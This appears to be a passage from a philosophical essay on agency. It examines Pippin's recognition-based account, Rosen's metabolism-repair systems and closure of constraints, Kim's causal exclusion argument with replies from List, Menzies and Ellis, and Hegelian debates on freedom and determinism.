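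Davidson's argument from two reasons also applies here. Suppose the woman will inherit the house if she stays. She can truthfully tell everyone that her father needs her, and they may all accept this as a good reason, although she stays for the house. Their agreement can settle which reasons would justify her staying, but not which reason she is acting on. Pippin can answer, like Anscombe's defenders, that the truth would come out if her father changed his will, but he then faces the same causalist rejoinder as they do.

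### Can there be agents without recognition?

A castaway who has lived alone on an island for 20 years still seems to be an agent, since she rations her food and keeps a promise to a dead friend, though nobody is there to recognise her. Pippin can easily account for her, because she learned to give and weigh reasons among other people and can still answer to them in their absence. Someone who had grown up alone would be harder for him to explain. She might build a shelter, notice that it leaks and mend it, but he would have to say that she pursues ends as a clever animal does, without being able to ask whether those ends are justified. This is a plausible guess about human beings, who learn to reason from others. But if it is only that, recognition is a condition for *becoming* a full agent, not what full agency consists in.

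People who are denied recognition pose a harder problem for Pippin's view. Under slavery in the American South, the law treated human beings as property. If being an agent is a standing that others confer, it seems to follow that enslaved people were not agents, and that their owners were not mistaken about them. Pippin's defenders can reply that enslaved people recognised one another. They can also argue that slavery contradicted itself, because owners gave enslaved people orders and courts tried them for crimes, which makes sense only with people who can answer for what they do. Hegel adds in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that the master does not get what he wants either, because recognition is worth little from someone whose judgement he refuses to respect.

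These replies explain why slavery was unstable and incoherent, but it was wrong because the owners refused to acknowledge the agency that enslaved people already had. Agency is more like speaking a language than holding citizenship. A child learns English only from people who speak it with her, but she can still speak it if they later refuse to listen. On this weaker view, recognition helps people develop their agency and gives them room to exercise it. Refusing to recognize people is then a mistake about them as well as an injury to them, which is hard to explain if agency is a standing that others confer.

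Another objection is that the account is circular. If recognition makes people agents, and only agents can recognise anyone, nobody could have been the first agent. This puzzle about timing has a fairly simple solution. Parents treat a baby as answerable a little before she is, and she gradually becomes so. Human communities may have developed the practice just as gradually. The puzzle about explanation is deeper, since the woman is an agent because her brother recognises her, and he is one because she recognises him.

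Pippin can reply that this is reciprocity, and that some things exist only in such a circle. A banknote is money because each person accepts it in the belief that others will, and no first acceptance made it money. But the people who accept banknotes already want things and understand what a payment is. Likewise, the brother can hold his sister answerable only if he can already understand a reason and care about the answer. So mutual recognition cannot be the source of these abilities, though it can turn beings who have them into people who owe one another reasons.

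## Organisms as producers of their own causes

Hegel traced the abilities that recognition presupposes to the internal purposes of living things. He came to base his case for such purposes on the way an organism's parts maintain one another, a pattern he could describe only in outline. The American biologist Robert Rosen began to describe it mathematically in 1958 and stated his theory most fully in *Life Itself* (1991).

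### Rosen's three maps

Rosen begins with a function, b = f(a), which turns a into b. He calls a the material cause of b and f the efficient cause, and each is an answer to the question "why b?" In physics, f might be a law of motion, and nothing in the moving system accounts for the law. In an organism, f might be a set of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions without being changed by them. The question "why f?" then has an answer inside the system, because the organism makes its own enzymes.

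Rosen deliberately ignored what the components are made of. Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, gives an example that helps justify this choice. Calcium levels rise and fall rhythmically in many types of cell. The rhythms differ greatly between cell types, although much the same channels and pumps produce them, so the relations between the components must matter.

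A metabolism-repair system, or (M,R)-system, has three maps.

1. Metabolism, f: A → B, turns materials A into products B.
2. Repair, Φ: B → H(A, B), uses the products to make a new f when the old one wears out. H(A, B) is the set of possible maps from A to B.
3. Replication, β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B)), uses f to make a new Φ, which also wears out. The word has nothing to do with offspring here.

In short:

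B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = β(f)

*Closing the Loop* (2024) points out that without replication, the efficient cause of repair would lie outside the system. But the replication map β also needs an efficient cause, and so does that cause. Rosen stops the regress by identifying β with B, a product of the system's own metabolism, so the last equation becomes Φ = B(f). Metabolism (f) makes B, B makes the repair map (Φ), and the repair map makes metabolism.

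Treating a product as a map is odd, and Rosen justifies it indirectly. Suppose there are two products, b₁ and b₂, and two possible metabolisms, f and g. One repair map turns b₁ into f and b₂ into g, and another does the reverse. If b₁ yielded f, the first repair map must have been used, so b₁ provides a rule that leads from f back to a repair map, as β should. The rule fails if a third repair map turns both products into f, because b₁ could then yield f through either the first map or the third. Rosen therefore has to assume that no two possible repair maps turn the product in question into the same metabolism.

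Even with that assumption, working out which repair map was at work is different from making one, just as identifying a boot from its footprint is different from making the boot. Siekmann reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He says that anyone can mathematically label some element of B with a suitable map, but nothing in the rest of the construction guarantees that a real system contains one. He therefore treats Rosen's slogan that organisms are "closed to efficient causation" as a hypothesis for biologists to test.

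### Three reactions

*Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) notes that Rosen never worked out a chemical example. Later researchers devised a small one, which *Stability and robustness of asymptotic autocatalytic systems* writes as three reactions. In these reactions, S, T and U are molecules supplied from outside, and a catalyst is anything that speeds up a reaction, as an enzyme does.

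| Reaction | Catalyst | Role |
|---|---|---|
| S + T → ST | STU | metabolism |
| ST + U → STU | SU | replaces STU |
| S + U → SU | STU | replaces SU |

A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces every efficient cause that its processes need. The efficient causes here are STU and SU, and the reactions produce both. There is no regress because STU catalyses two of the reactions.

The system is still open to matter and energy. S, T and U keep coming in, the products decay into waste, and everything stops if the supply does. *Naturalizing relevance realization* explains that an organism must be open in this way because it has to work constantly to rebuild its parts, and it can do so only by drawing energy from its surroundings. The two sealed blocks of metal, by contrast, exchanged nothing with their surroundings, but neither block produced the other or anything else that acted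 on it.

*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* (Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer simulation of the three reactions, with invented reaction rates and arbitrary units. When catalysts decayed slowly, 0.135 units of STU were enough to start the system, which then kept itself going. With faster decay it needed 11.46 units, and beyond a critical rate it always died out. When the researchers removed all the STU from a running system, the remaining molecules made more, and the system returned to its earlier state. But a system that had died out did not revive when they lowered the decay rate again. This looks like healing and death, although every step in the simulation follows the ordinary chemical rule that molecules react faster when there are more of them.

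### Can a computer simulate an organism?

Rosen would have objected to this simulation, because he claimed to have proved that a system closed to efficient causation has no computable model. He used "mechanism" for systems whose models are all computable, so he concluded that organisms are not mechanisms. If such a system had a computable model, he argued, its elements would have to be separable, with a distinct physical state for each role an element plays. But in the loop one thing plays several roles, since B is both a product and the maker of Φ. Separating these roles creates a further component that needs its own maker. That maker's roles must then be separated too, so the model is never complete.

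Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in several articles from 2006 onwards that Rosen's proof is flawed. *Integral Biomathics* summarises a similar objection, that the machines Rosen contrasted with organisms are not a realistic formal account of artificial life. Rosen's defenders, notably A. H. Louie, have rejected the criticism. If the criticism is right, Rosen has not shown that simulation is impossible, but showing that it is possible would take a further argument.

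Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, supply one. They use the lambda calculus, a notation for computable functions in which an expression can be a function in one place and an input in another. With fA for "f applied to A", Rosen's equations become:

fA = B

ΦB = f

Bf = Φ

Replacing Φ in the middle equation by Bf, and then each B by fA, leaves an equation for f alone:

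((fA)f)(fA) = f

Let G be the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA). The equation then requires a fixed point of G, meaning an f that G returns unchanged. For example, 4 is a fixed point of "halve it and add 2". The lambda calculus contains an expression, Y, that gives a fixed point of any function, so f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it.

This establishes that Rosen's equations are consistent and that three programs can each write the next. The circle that Rosen thought ruled out computation is ordinary recursion, in which a function is defined in terms of itself. Some of Rosen's defenders reply that the circle is "impredicative", meaning that it defines a thing by reference to a collection that includes it, and that nothing impredicative is computable. Mossio and colleagues answer that the circle is not impredicative, and that programmers already use impredicative systems.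 But solving the equations falls far short of modelling life, because an expression that returns itself whatever its input also satisfies all three without repairing anything.

They also concede part of Rosen's case. Rosen distinguished a model, whose causes are arranged like those of the thing it models, from a simulation, which only reproduces behaviour. In a Turing machine, a mathematical idealisation of a computer, the only efficient cause is the head that reads the tape, and no program builds the head that runs it. They agree that life is not computable in this sense, and claim only that a computer can simulate closure.

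Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, treat the claim that organisms generate their own catalysts as uncontroversial, but the claim that organisms cannot be simulated as disputed. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, objects that Rosen's argument assumes one can model living things without regard to time or material. Despite such objections, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) holds that closure separates living systems from every mechanism, and that a system has closure either completely or not at all.

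The outcome of this dispute does not settle whether organisms involve anything besides efficient causes. A computer can simulate the three reactions without producing any STU. Even if some cell's chemistry turned out not to be computable, its molecules could still be acting on one another through ordinary efficient causation.

### Constraints and time scales

A biologist who looks into a cell for Rosen's efficient causes will have trouble finding them, because nearly everything in a cell acts on something. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, try to say which things count. They separate processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints, which shape a process and come through it unaltered. C is a constraint on the process that turns A into B, at a given time scale, if and only if:

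- C makes a difference, at that time scale, to how A becomes B;
- the features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process, at that time scale.

Blood vessels constrain the flow of oxygen, bringing it close to every cell when it would otherwise only diffuse. The vessels keep their shape while the blood circulates, although over the longer time scale of months the body may grow new ones. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds a molecule, then returns to its original form when the reaction ends. Many of these reactions would happen without the enzyme, but so slowly that they might take centuries.

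Montévil and Mossio identify constraints with Rosen's efficient causes, and the inputs that a process consumes with his material causes. This almost reverses Hegel's view that a cause passes its own content on to its effect, since a constraint passes on neither matter nor energy. They argue that this is true even of the heart, which seems to give its energy to the blood. On their account, the energy comes from chemicals that the heartbeat uses up in the muscle cells, while the heart's structure directs this energy and is still there for the next beat.

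Constraints can also depend on one another across time scales. An enzyme may process a molecule in a fraction of a second, but it falls apart after hours or days. The cell makes a new one with ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following a strand of messenger RNA. This process uses up neither the ribosome nor the strand, so at this slower scale they are the constraints and the enzyme is a product. Ribosomes wear out too, and the cell needs enzymes to build more. Montévil and Mossio use the term "closure of constraints" for a set of constraints in which each depends on others in the set and helps maintain others.

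No enzyme in this circle causes its own existence. Existing enzymes help build new ribosomes, which build later enzymes, so every cause comes before its effect. Only the *kind* of component recurs, as with the elm's leaves. But the leaf's purpose had to come from other leaves, many of them on trees long dead, whereas the circle of enzymes and ribosomes runs within the life of one cell.

### A flame, a cell and a thermostat

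A candle flame, like a wood fire, keeps itself going by vaporising its own fuel. The wick and the solid wax constrain the burning, but the candlemaker supplied them and the flame destroys them. The flame may still maintain one constraint on itself, the rising current of hot air. The current draws in fresh oxygen and shapes the flame, and the burning keeps the current moving, much as a river deepens the bed that guides it. In a cell, many different constraints produce and repair one another. The membrane, for example, keeps the enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to build it. This difference gives a more definite meaning to the Hegelian answer that a fire has no organs.

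Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think it highly unlikely that closure occurs outside biology, but they treat it as an open controversy whether things like flames have some simpler form of self-determination. Critics of the theory suspect that its definitions include too many simple nonliving systems, and the three reactions suggest that they are right. If a chemist got the reactions to run in a beaker, STU and SU would each survive the reactions they speed up, and each would depend on the other. The mixture would then meet the definition of closure of constraints above, though few people would call it alive. Montévil and Mossio deliberately leave open whether closure is sufficient for life.

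The definition does exclude feedback. A thermostat's switch controls the boiler and the boiler's heat moves the switch, but if the switch corrodes, the boiler will not make another. Gambarotto and Mossio (2022), in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*, distinguish closure from the water cycle in the same way. Water evaporates, falls as rain and runs back to the sea because of the sun's heat and the earth's gravity, and the cycle helps maintain neither. In feedback, each part depends on the others for its state, whereas in closure the controlling parts depend on one another for their existence. Hegel needed wholes of this sort to get beyond reciprocity, and closure gives biologists a way to look for them.

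### Explaining purpose, or starting from it

On this basis, Gambarotto and Mossio offer an account of internal purpose. A system with closure exists partly because of what it does, so its own conditions of existence can count as the goal of its activity. An artefact may also exist because of what it does, but only because a maker wants it to do that. They add that this account does not require the future to act on the past, a mind that intends the result, or a special living force.

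Gambarotto and Mossio then distinguish two ways of doing research on organisms. The first is "organisationism", which they see as inherited from Kant. Its proponents ask how parts must fit together to form a purposive whole, and Rosen's maps and the closure of constraints are both answers. The second is the Hegelian stance, which they find in enactivism, a school of cognitive science that holds that perceiving and thinking grow out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings. Enactivists take it as given that organisms have purposes, and use those purposes to explain what organisms do. Gambarotto and Mossio take Hegel's claim that purpose is the truth of mechanism to mean that purpose is part of the explanation as well as something to be explained.

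The two approaches can work together. Some cancer biologists, for example, assume that single cells are purposive agents and then explain tumours by how those cells constrain one another. An explanation can legitimately rely on something that is itself unexplained, as Newton's did with gravity. But Gambarotto and Mossio admit that Hegel makes no progress on Kant's problem of how parts could produce a purposive whole. A biologist who starts by assuming purposive organisms cannot cite her success as evidence about whether efficient causes are enough to produce them, a question that only organisationists are trying to answer.

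### From self-maintenance to agency

Gambarotto and Mossio say that closure is necessary for biological autonomy but not sufficient, because autonomous systems must also act on their surroundings and regulate themselves. Requiring more than closure makes sense, since a woman under general anaesthetic keeps making enzymes and mending membranes but performs no actions.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to say exactly what closure leaves out. They separate four conditions that writers on the subject often run together:

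- *autonomy*: the system regenerates its own constraints while matter flows through it;
- *goal-directedness*: its activity tends to keep it viable, that is, able to go on existing;
- *agency*: it adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may come, by means of its own organisation;
- *open-endedness*: it can rebuild what it senses, how it acts, and the norms that define its future viability.

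Their method is to delete relations from a complete diagram of a cell-like system. The diagram builds on Jannie Hofmeyr's successor to Rosen's, which replaces metabolism and repair with the fabrication and assembly of components. To this they add a chain from outside signals to inside signals to responses, and a characteristic time for every process. If they delete the chain, the system still produces all its own efficient causes, so it keeps closure and autonomy. But it can no longer adjust its relations with its surroundings, so on their definition it is no longer an agent. They insist that the deletions do not rank organisms from lower to higher or retrace evolution.

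"Anticipation" need not involve foresight. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in short runs and tumbles between them, which changes its direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of certain nutrients has risen over the last few seconds, so on the whole it moves towards food it has not reached yet. It uses a past trend to respond to a likely future, with receptors and filaments that it built from earlier food. An anaesthetised patient and the mixture in the beaker lack most of this.

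The bacterium can also make mistakes, such as swimming towards chemicals that it cannot digest, because they fit the same receptors as nutrients. The causal theory of action left a gap by taking for granted the plan that set the standard of correctness. In the bacterium, the standard seems to come from the system itself, since swimming towards a useless chemical is a mistake because it does nothing for the organisation that produces the swimming.

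A sceptic can doubt that this is a standard at all. The simulated reactions had two stable states under the same conditions, one in which the system ran and one in which it was extinct. The equations describe both, and nothing in them makes the first a success or the second a failure. Defenders of closure will answer that things could go well or badly for a system only while it is running. That is true, and it follows that an extinct system has no interests, but not that a running one has an interest in continuing. The defenders' best evidence is that biologists can hardly describe a heart or a receptor without saying what would count as its failing. Kant could accept this evidence but treat it as a fact about how biologists think rather than about organisms.

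Even if the sceptic is wrong and closure does set a standard, that standard is always viability. The woman who walks for her health meets it, but she might also give her brother a kidney. She might consider this the best thing she ever does, although it leaves her body a little less able to go on existing. Open-endedness comes closest to covering this case, because an open-ended system can rebuild its norms. But López-Díaz and Gershenson define those norms by how they affect future viability, and she is putting something else ahead of her own viability. Their theory is about *biological* agency, and it fits the bacterium much better than it fits the stepping back from desires that Hegel thought essential to the will.

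### Whether closure helps the mechanist

Rosen hoped that closure would put organisms beyond mechanistic explanation, but each link in the loop is one thing acting on another. STU speeds up a reaction, a ribosome joins amino acids, and a receptor changes shape when a molecule binds to it. Siekmann concludes that Rosen's models are one type of mechanistic model, with special assumptions about which components produce which. If internal purpose consists in closure, an arrangement of efficient causes is enough for it, and mechanists can account for internal purpose, which Hegel thought they could not do.

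Some defenders of closure reply that it is emergent. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, argue that parts in a certain configuration have causal powers that they lack when separate. A blood vessel guides blood because its cells form a tube, and no single cell is tubular. This is correct, but mechanists can already include the arrangement of parts in their explanations. Mossio and Moreno also argue that closure can be an emergent form of causation without the whole acting on its own parts, so their version adds no cause that a mechanist would have to reject.

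*Genealogies of organizational closure* attributes to Rosen the more radical idea that the components of an organism can exchange causal roles, each serving as material, formal, efficient or final cause, and that this never happens in nonliving nature. At least part of this exchange requires only chemistry, since ST is the product of one reaction and the raw material of the next, and STU is first a product and then a catalyst.

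A Hegelian may object that all these theories rest on too much mechanism from the start. In *The Category of Life, Mechanistic Reduction, and the Uniqueness of Biology*, Kisner charges that some theorists who mean to leave mechanism behind still tacitly rely on it. He accepts that life requires mechanical and chemical processes but holds that they do not fully determine it. He compares life to a Van Gogh painting, which could not exist without its pigments but cannot be adequately explained by describing them. The comparison supports a claim about explanation, not determination, because anyone who put the same pigments in the same places on another canvas would reproduce the picture, whether or not he knew what he was painting. To show that life is more than an arrangement of efficient causes, Kisner would need two physically identical things, one alive and one not, and the painting gives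 no reason to expect such a pair.

López-Díaz and Gershenson are more cautious. They too treat Aristotle's four causes as explanatory roles, not as forces or substances. In their view, we can explain how a protein speeds up a reaction by describing only efficient causes, but not how that protein belongs to an organisation that maintains it. A mechanist can agree, if the description can cover the whole loop over the time it takes to renew itself. A record of every push and binding in a cell during one second would include the enzyme at work, but not why the cell has it.

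## Whether physical causes leave the agent anything to do

When a woman walks for her health, nerves fire, muscles contract and her legs move, and each has a physical cause. If those causes are enough to produce every movement, it is hard to see what her desire for health contributes, or what she contributes herself. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument against the view that the mind depends on the brain but is not identical with it.

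### Kim's argument

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* presents the argument as a clash between four principles. Applied to the walk, they are roughly:

1. The woman's desire for health causes her legs to move.
2. Her desire is distinct from every physical state of her brain.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
4. An event with a sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent processes both produce it, as when a dropped match and a bolt of lightning set fire to the same house.

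The movement of her legs is a physical event, so by the third principle some physical state is sufficient for it. Her desire is not that state, by the second principle, and it is not an independent process like the lightning, because it depends on her brain. The fourth principle therefore implies that her desire does not cause her legs to move, which contradicts the first.

The third principle, the completeness of physics, is unrelated to Rosen's closure and the closure of constraints, which concern whether a system makes its own working parts. A bacterium could make all of its enzymes whether or not physics is complete. Completeness is also weaker than the claim that physical events have *only* physical causes. That claim would rule out a separate mental cause without the fourth principle.

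Philosophers often defend completeness with conservation laws. Descartes thought that the total of mass times speed stays constant, which left the mind free to change the direction in which a body moves. Leibniz argued that the conserved quantity includes direction, and Helmholtz later added the conservation of energy. But these laws describe what happens in a system when nothing acts on it from outside, so they cannot show that nothing outside acts on the physical world. The success of neuroscience is better evidence. Researchers have traced many kinds of behaviour to processes in nerve cells without needing a nonphysical cause at any step. If some physical events happen by chance, defenders of completeness can say instead that physical conditions fix the probability of each event.

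Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that an event's mental properties are distinct from its physical ones. His causal theory of action therefore still faces the question of whether mental properties make any difference to what happens. On his theory, the man who poisoned Charles acted out of mercy if his desire to show mercy caused the act. If that desire had its effect only through its electrical and chemical properties, it seems not to matter that it was a desire to show mercy. Davidson can reply that events cause other events however we describe them, so it is a mistake to ask which property was responsible for the effect. But this reply makes it hard to see why explaining an action requires a desire *for* something, rather than just any event that moves the body.

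The argument also threatens a self-determining whole if the whole is more than its organised parts. If every molecule in an elm has a sufficient physical cause for its motion, the elm has nothing left to move. But if the elm is just those molecules organised in that way, the elm and its molecules are not rival causes. Agent causalists, who hold that a person herself causes events in her brain, cannot easily say the same of a person. They usually have to deny that earlier physical events were sufficient to cause those brain events.

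A Hegelian might reply that ends do not compete with physical causes because ends are not efficient causes. Scholz (2022), in *Teleology and Basic Actions*, points out that Hegel says a purpose is neither a force nor a cause, and calls the difference between final and efficient causes "of the utmost importance". This protects explanations by ends, since the exclusion argument rules out only a second cause. But it does not answer Davidson's question of what makes it true that someone acts for one end rather than another. If the answer is that a desire for the first end causes the action, the exclusion argument applies to that desire.

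### The pigeon and the monkey

Stephen Yablo rejects the fourth principle, and his best-known example is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too. Yablo concludes that the cause was the target's being red. On his view, a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes just enough detail to account for the effect.

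List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this into a test. One property makes a difference to another if, in all relevantly similar situations:

- whenever the first is present, so is the second;
- whenever the first is absent, so is the second.

Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "A dose above 50" fails the first condition, because 100 milligrams would not have cured her. "A dose of exactly 150" fails the second, because 200 would also have cured her. "A dose of at least 150" passes both.

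They apply the test to experiments by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded single neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. The rates were averages, so many different sequences of firing could give the same rate and presumably encode the same intention. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and one sequence encodes this intention. That sequence is sufficient for the reaching. But if the neurons had fired in a slightly different order at the same rate, the monkey would still have reached for the fruit, so the sequence fails the second condition. The intention meets both conditions, as long as the monkey would not have reached for the fruit without it.

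In this case the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what we would expect from Kim's argument. List and Menzies say that this happens when the effect does not depend on how the brain realises the intention. If the effect does depend on how the brain realises it, both the intention and its realisation can be causes. In other systems, the lower-level cause excludes the higher-level one. On their account, then, we have to investigate a system to find out whether the exclusion principle is true of it.

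This reply concedes a great deal to efficient causation, since the sequence of firing is still sufficient for the reaching and the intention adds no extra push. List and Menzies deny only that whatever is sufficient for an effect is its cause. Kim could accept all of this and say that he wanted to know what *produces* the movement. For example, a gardener who forgets to water her plants makes a difference to whether they die, but she does not act on them. Raatikainen (2018) argues that Kim's premises do not fit well with any systematic theory of causation. If so, Kim cannot appeal to production without saying more about what it is.

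Critics have also attacked the test itself. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, offers an alternative theory built on Yablo's work and doubts that the exclusion principle fails even if causes are difference-makers. A further problem is that, in the monkey experiment, the average firing rate passes the test just as well as the intention does, and it is a physical property. A defender of the intention could say that the intention *is* the firing rate, but this gives up the second principle, that mental causes are distinct from physical ones. Or she could say that creatures with different brains could share the intention but not the firing rate. That is plausible, but among situations involving this monkey, the two vary together.

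Proportionality therefore gives us a good reason to look beyond single neurons for the causes of action. It also allows the woman's desire to be a cause of her walk in the same sense that redness is a cause of the peck. But the test applies equally to drugs and pigeons, so we cannot use it to determine which systems with higher-level causes are agents.

### Whether the whole acts on its parts

In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), the physicist George Ellis argues that higher levels of organization act on the levels below by changing the constraints under which physical laws operate. When a woman learns something, the connections between her neurons change, and later electrical signals take different routes through her brain. No law of physics changes, but he holds that what she learned helps determine where the signals go.

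Ellis publishes part of an exchange with another physicist, Carlo Rovelli, who accepts that smoking causes cancer. Rovelli argues that smoking is itself an enormous collection of possible microscopic arrangements, which develop by physical laws into the arrangements we call cancer. He imagines two planets with slightly different chess rules. On one, a player may castle after moving the king. This very high-level difference cannot be the only one, because players who remember different rules have different connections in their brains. Rovelli concludes that a higher level is never an extra factor that could vary while the microphysics stayed the same.

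Ellis answers that this is right about short periods, when the brain's structure hardly changes, but wrong about longer ones. The brain learns and information keeps arriving from outside, so its physical state on Monday does not determine what it will do on Friday. This is true, but completeness does not require all the causes of an action to be inside the brain, and Rovelli had already said that he would include as much of the surroundings as turned out to matter.

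Ellis calls this the "whole universe gambit" and raises several objections. One is that weather is chaotic, so nobody can predict far ahead whether a person will need an umbrella. But a chaotic system can be deterministic, so our failure to predict it does not show a gap in its causes. Another is quantum uncertainty, which does count against a physics that fixes every outcome, but Rovelli claimed only that microphysics fixes the probabilities. Ellis also argues that a brain can store the same news in many different ways, so the arrival of the news does not determine which connections will change. This is true if the news is described by its content. But the news reaches the brain as particular sounds or patterns of light, and Ellis would have to show that these, together with the exact state of the brain, leave the outcome open.

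Ellis accepts that, given the constraints in place at any moment, physics alone determines the next step. The constraints change through further steps of the same kind, so a longer period involves no new kind of cause. He is right that we could not find out from a record of electrical currents what the woman had learned, or why it mattered to what she did next, but this is a point about explanation rather than causation.

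### A system with two laws

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) make a more exact proposal in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They argue that if all causes belong to one level, we can never say where an action begins. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons, then to the motor cortex, and so on, but the series either never ends or runs in a circle through the brain and its surroundings. Hegel also found both the endless series and reciprocal action inadequate, though Ohmura and colleagues arrive at these two outcomes independently. They conclude that an action must begin at a higher level, which acts on the level below.

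The difficulty is that higher-level states normally *supervene* on lower-level ones, which means that they cannot change unless something at the lower level changes. A picture made of printed dots, for example, cannot change unless some of the dots do. Let x be the lower-level state, and let X = b(x) be the higher-level state that it fixes. Suppose the next lower-level state depends on both:

x at the next moment = p(x, X)

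Replacing X by b(x) gives p(x, b(x)), which depends on x alone. Ohmura and colleagues infer that X has no causal power, but this doesn't seem to follow. The substitution shows that the equation can be written without X, which leaves open whether X makes a difference. The temperature of a gas supervenes on the motion of its molecules, so a complete molecular description can omit it in the same way, but most people would still say that a rise in temperature can burst a balloon.

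Their solution is to add a higher-level state, c, that does *not* supervene on x and has a law of its own. Leaving out some inputs, the model has two laws:

x at the next moment = p(x, error)

c at the next moment = P(c)

The state c is a list that selects and orders some of the system's functions to form an equation. The error measures how far the system is from satisfying that equation, and the lower level adjusts x to reduce the error. Ohmura and colleagues say P plays the role of the "I".

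Suppose one function multiplies a number by 3 and another adds 2. The list c sets the requirement that the order in which they are applied should not matter. Starting from 5, adding first gives (5 + 2) × 3 = 21 and multiplying first gives 5 × 3 + 2 = 17, so the error is 4. The lower level gradually changes the multiplier from 3 to 1. Both orders now give 7, the error is zero, and the system comes to rest. Then P changes the list, and the new requirement is that adding and then multiplying should give the same result as multiplying alone. The first gives 7 and the second gives 5, so the error is 2 and the system starts to move again. Ohmura and colleagues hold that an action begins in this way, with a change in the requirement that comes before any change in the two functions.

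But the list c must be stored somewhere. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, say that the higher level includes additional physical things that select and order the functions. If we count those things as part of the physical state, the whole system obeys a single law again. The list is then one physical part of the system acting on another, much as a timer acts on a boiler, rather than the whole acting on its parts.

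Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that, in the language of physics, their model is an ordinary deterministic system. They think the language of causes adds a direction. Warming a room changes a thermometer's reading, but changing the reading does not warm the room, and physical equations do not always show this difference. Similarly, changing the list in their model alters the functions, but not the other way round. They call the resulting dualism "descriptive, not ontological". By their own account, the model redescribes physical causes without adding a new one, although the one-way control it describes may be real and important.

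This also affects the answer to Kim. *Defining causal mechanism in dual process theory and two types of feedback control* (2026) claims that his argument does not apply to the two-law model, because he never considered a higher level made up of many elements. But his four principles do not depend on the number of elements. The model avoids the argument because the list is physical, so the second principle is false of it.

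The model also doesn't end the regress. Each state of the list comes from an earlier one by the law P, and Ohmura and colleagues say that past experience also influences how the list changes. They can answer that the cause of the action is at least inside the system, but the cause of a turnspit's motion is also inside it, and Kant refused to call the turnspit free. The system does differ from a turnspit in that it forms new requirements for itself. But Ohmura and colleagues admit that it is not yet fully clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals from within, and a person who acts for an end needs more than a list that changes by a rule.

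### Two readings of Hegel on determinism

Even a complete answer to Kim would leave an older problem unsolved. Whatever level the woman's decision belongs to, it has causes that go back to before she was born. Hegel's readers disagree about whether his account of freedom is compatible with such causes.

Christopher Yeomans thinks self-determination can allow a great deal of outside influence. Scholz quotes the central claim of his 2012 book, *Freedom and Reflection*, that people can determine themselves while under outside influences, some of which even help shape their self-determination. Yeomans finds the details in the *Logic*'s chapter on teleology, especially in its section on the means by which a purpose is carried out. In one of his examples, a man takes a remark as an insult and answers it with a punch. The remark comes from outside, but it is a reason to hit someone only because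 of how he interprets it. Scholz agrees that external conditions matter in this chapter but disputes where they come in. He thinks the section on means is about how a person takes immediate possession of her own body, and he places the insult in the earlier section on the purpose she forms.

Yeomans, in *Hegel's Philosophy of Action*, also draws on what the *Logic* says about possibility and necessity. People usually picture alternatives as several paths leading into the future from the same past. Yeomans thinks Hegel makes limited use of this picture but also has a deeper one, in which only one path leads from the actual past to the actual future. The alternatives are other paths, with different pasts as well as different futures, and the action settles which of them are relevant. Suppose a child is struggling with a shoelace. One parent sees a need and helps, while another sees a chance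 for the child to practise self-reliance. Each response partly determines what the situation was, and so which alternatives we should compare it with.

This explains how an action can express the agent even if her past allowed only one outcome. Someone who thinks freedom requires being able to act differently given the same past will not be satisfied, since the parent's way of seeing the child has causes too. But Yeomans mainly answers the question of explanation. He says that attributing free actions to people is largely a conceptual problem rather than a scientific or social one, and that we need concepts for how an agent produces her action. Her approval of the action is not enough, because she can also approve of her digestion or of what someone else does.

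Meyer (2024), in *Hegel on Free Will*, reads Hegel as a libertarian, someone who believes that we have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. He distinguishes two kinds of determinism. On the weak kind, *many* events regularly follow from earlier external events. Freedom needs this, because the woman could not plan to help her father without some idea of what would follow from her actions. On the strong kind, *all* events follow from earlier external events, and Meyer thinks this would make freedom impossible. Human actions are exceptions, but they are not random, because the agent determines them herself.

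Meyer draws partly on the *Logic*'s treatment of causality, where Hegel says that a cause is, in its own nature, the cause of itself, and that a living thing does not let outside causes simply take effect on it. Meyer also relies on section 7 of the *Philosophy of Right*, where the will knows what it has decided on as "a mere possibility by which it is not restricted". He takes this to mean that the woman who decided to stay with her father could have decided to go. On his reading, the ability to do otherwise is necessary for freedom but not sufficient, because Hegel says in section 15 that it is a delusion to equate freedom with arbitrary choice. A fully free will also determines its own content, which Meyer understands as making and following rules that it can recognise as its own.

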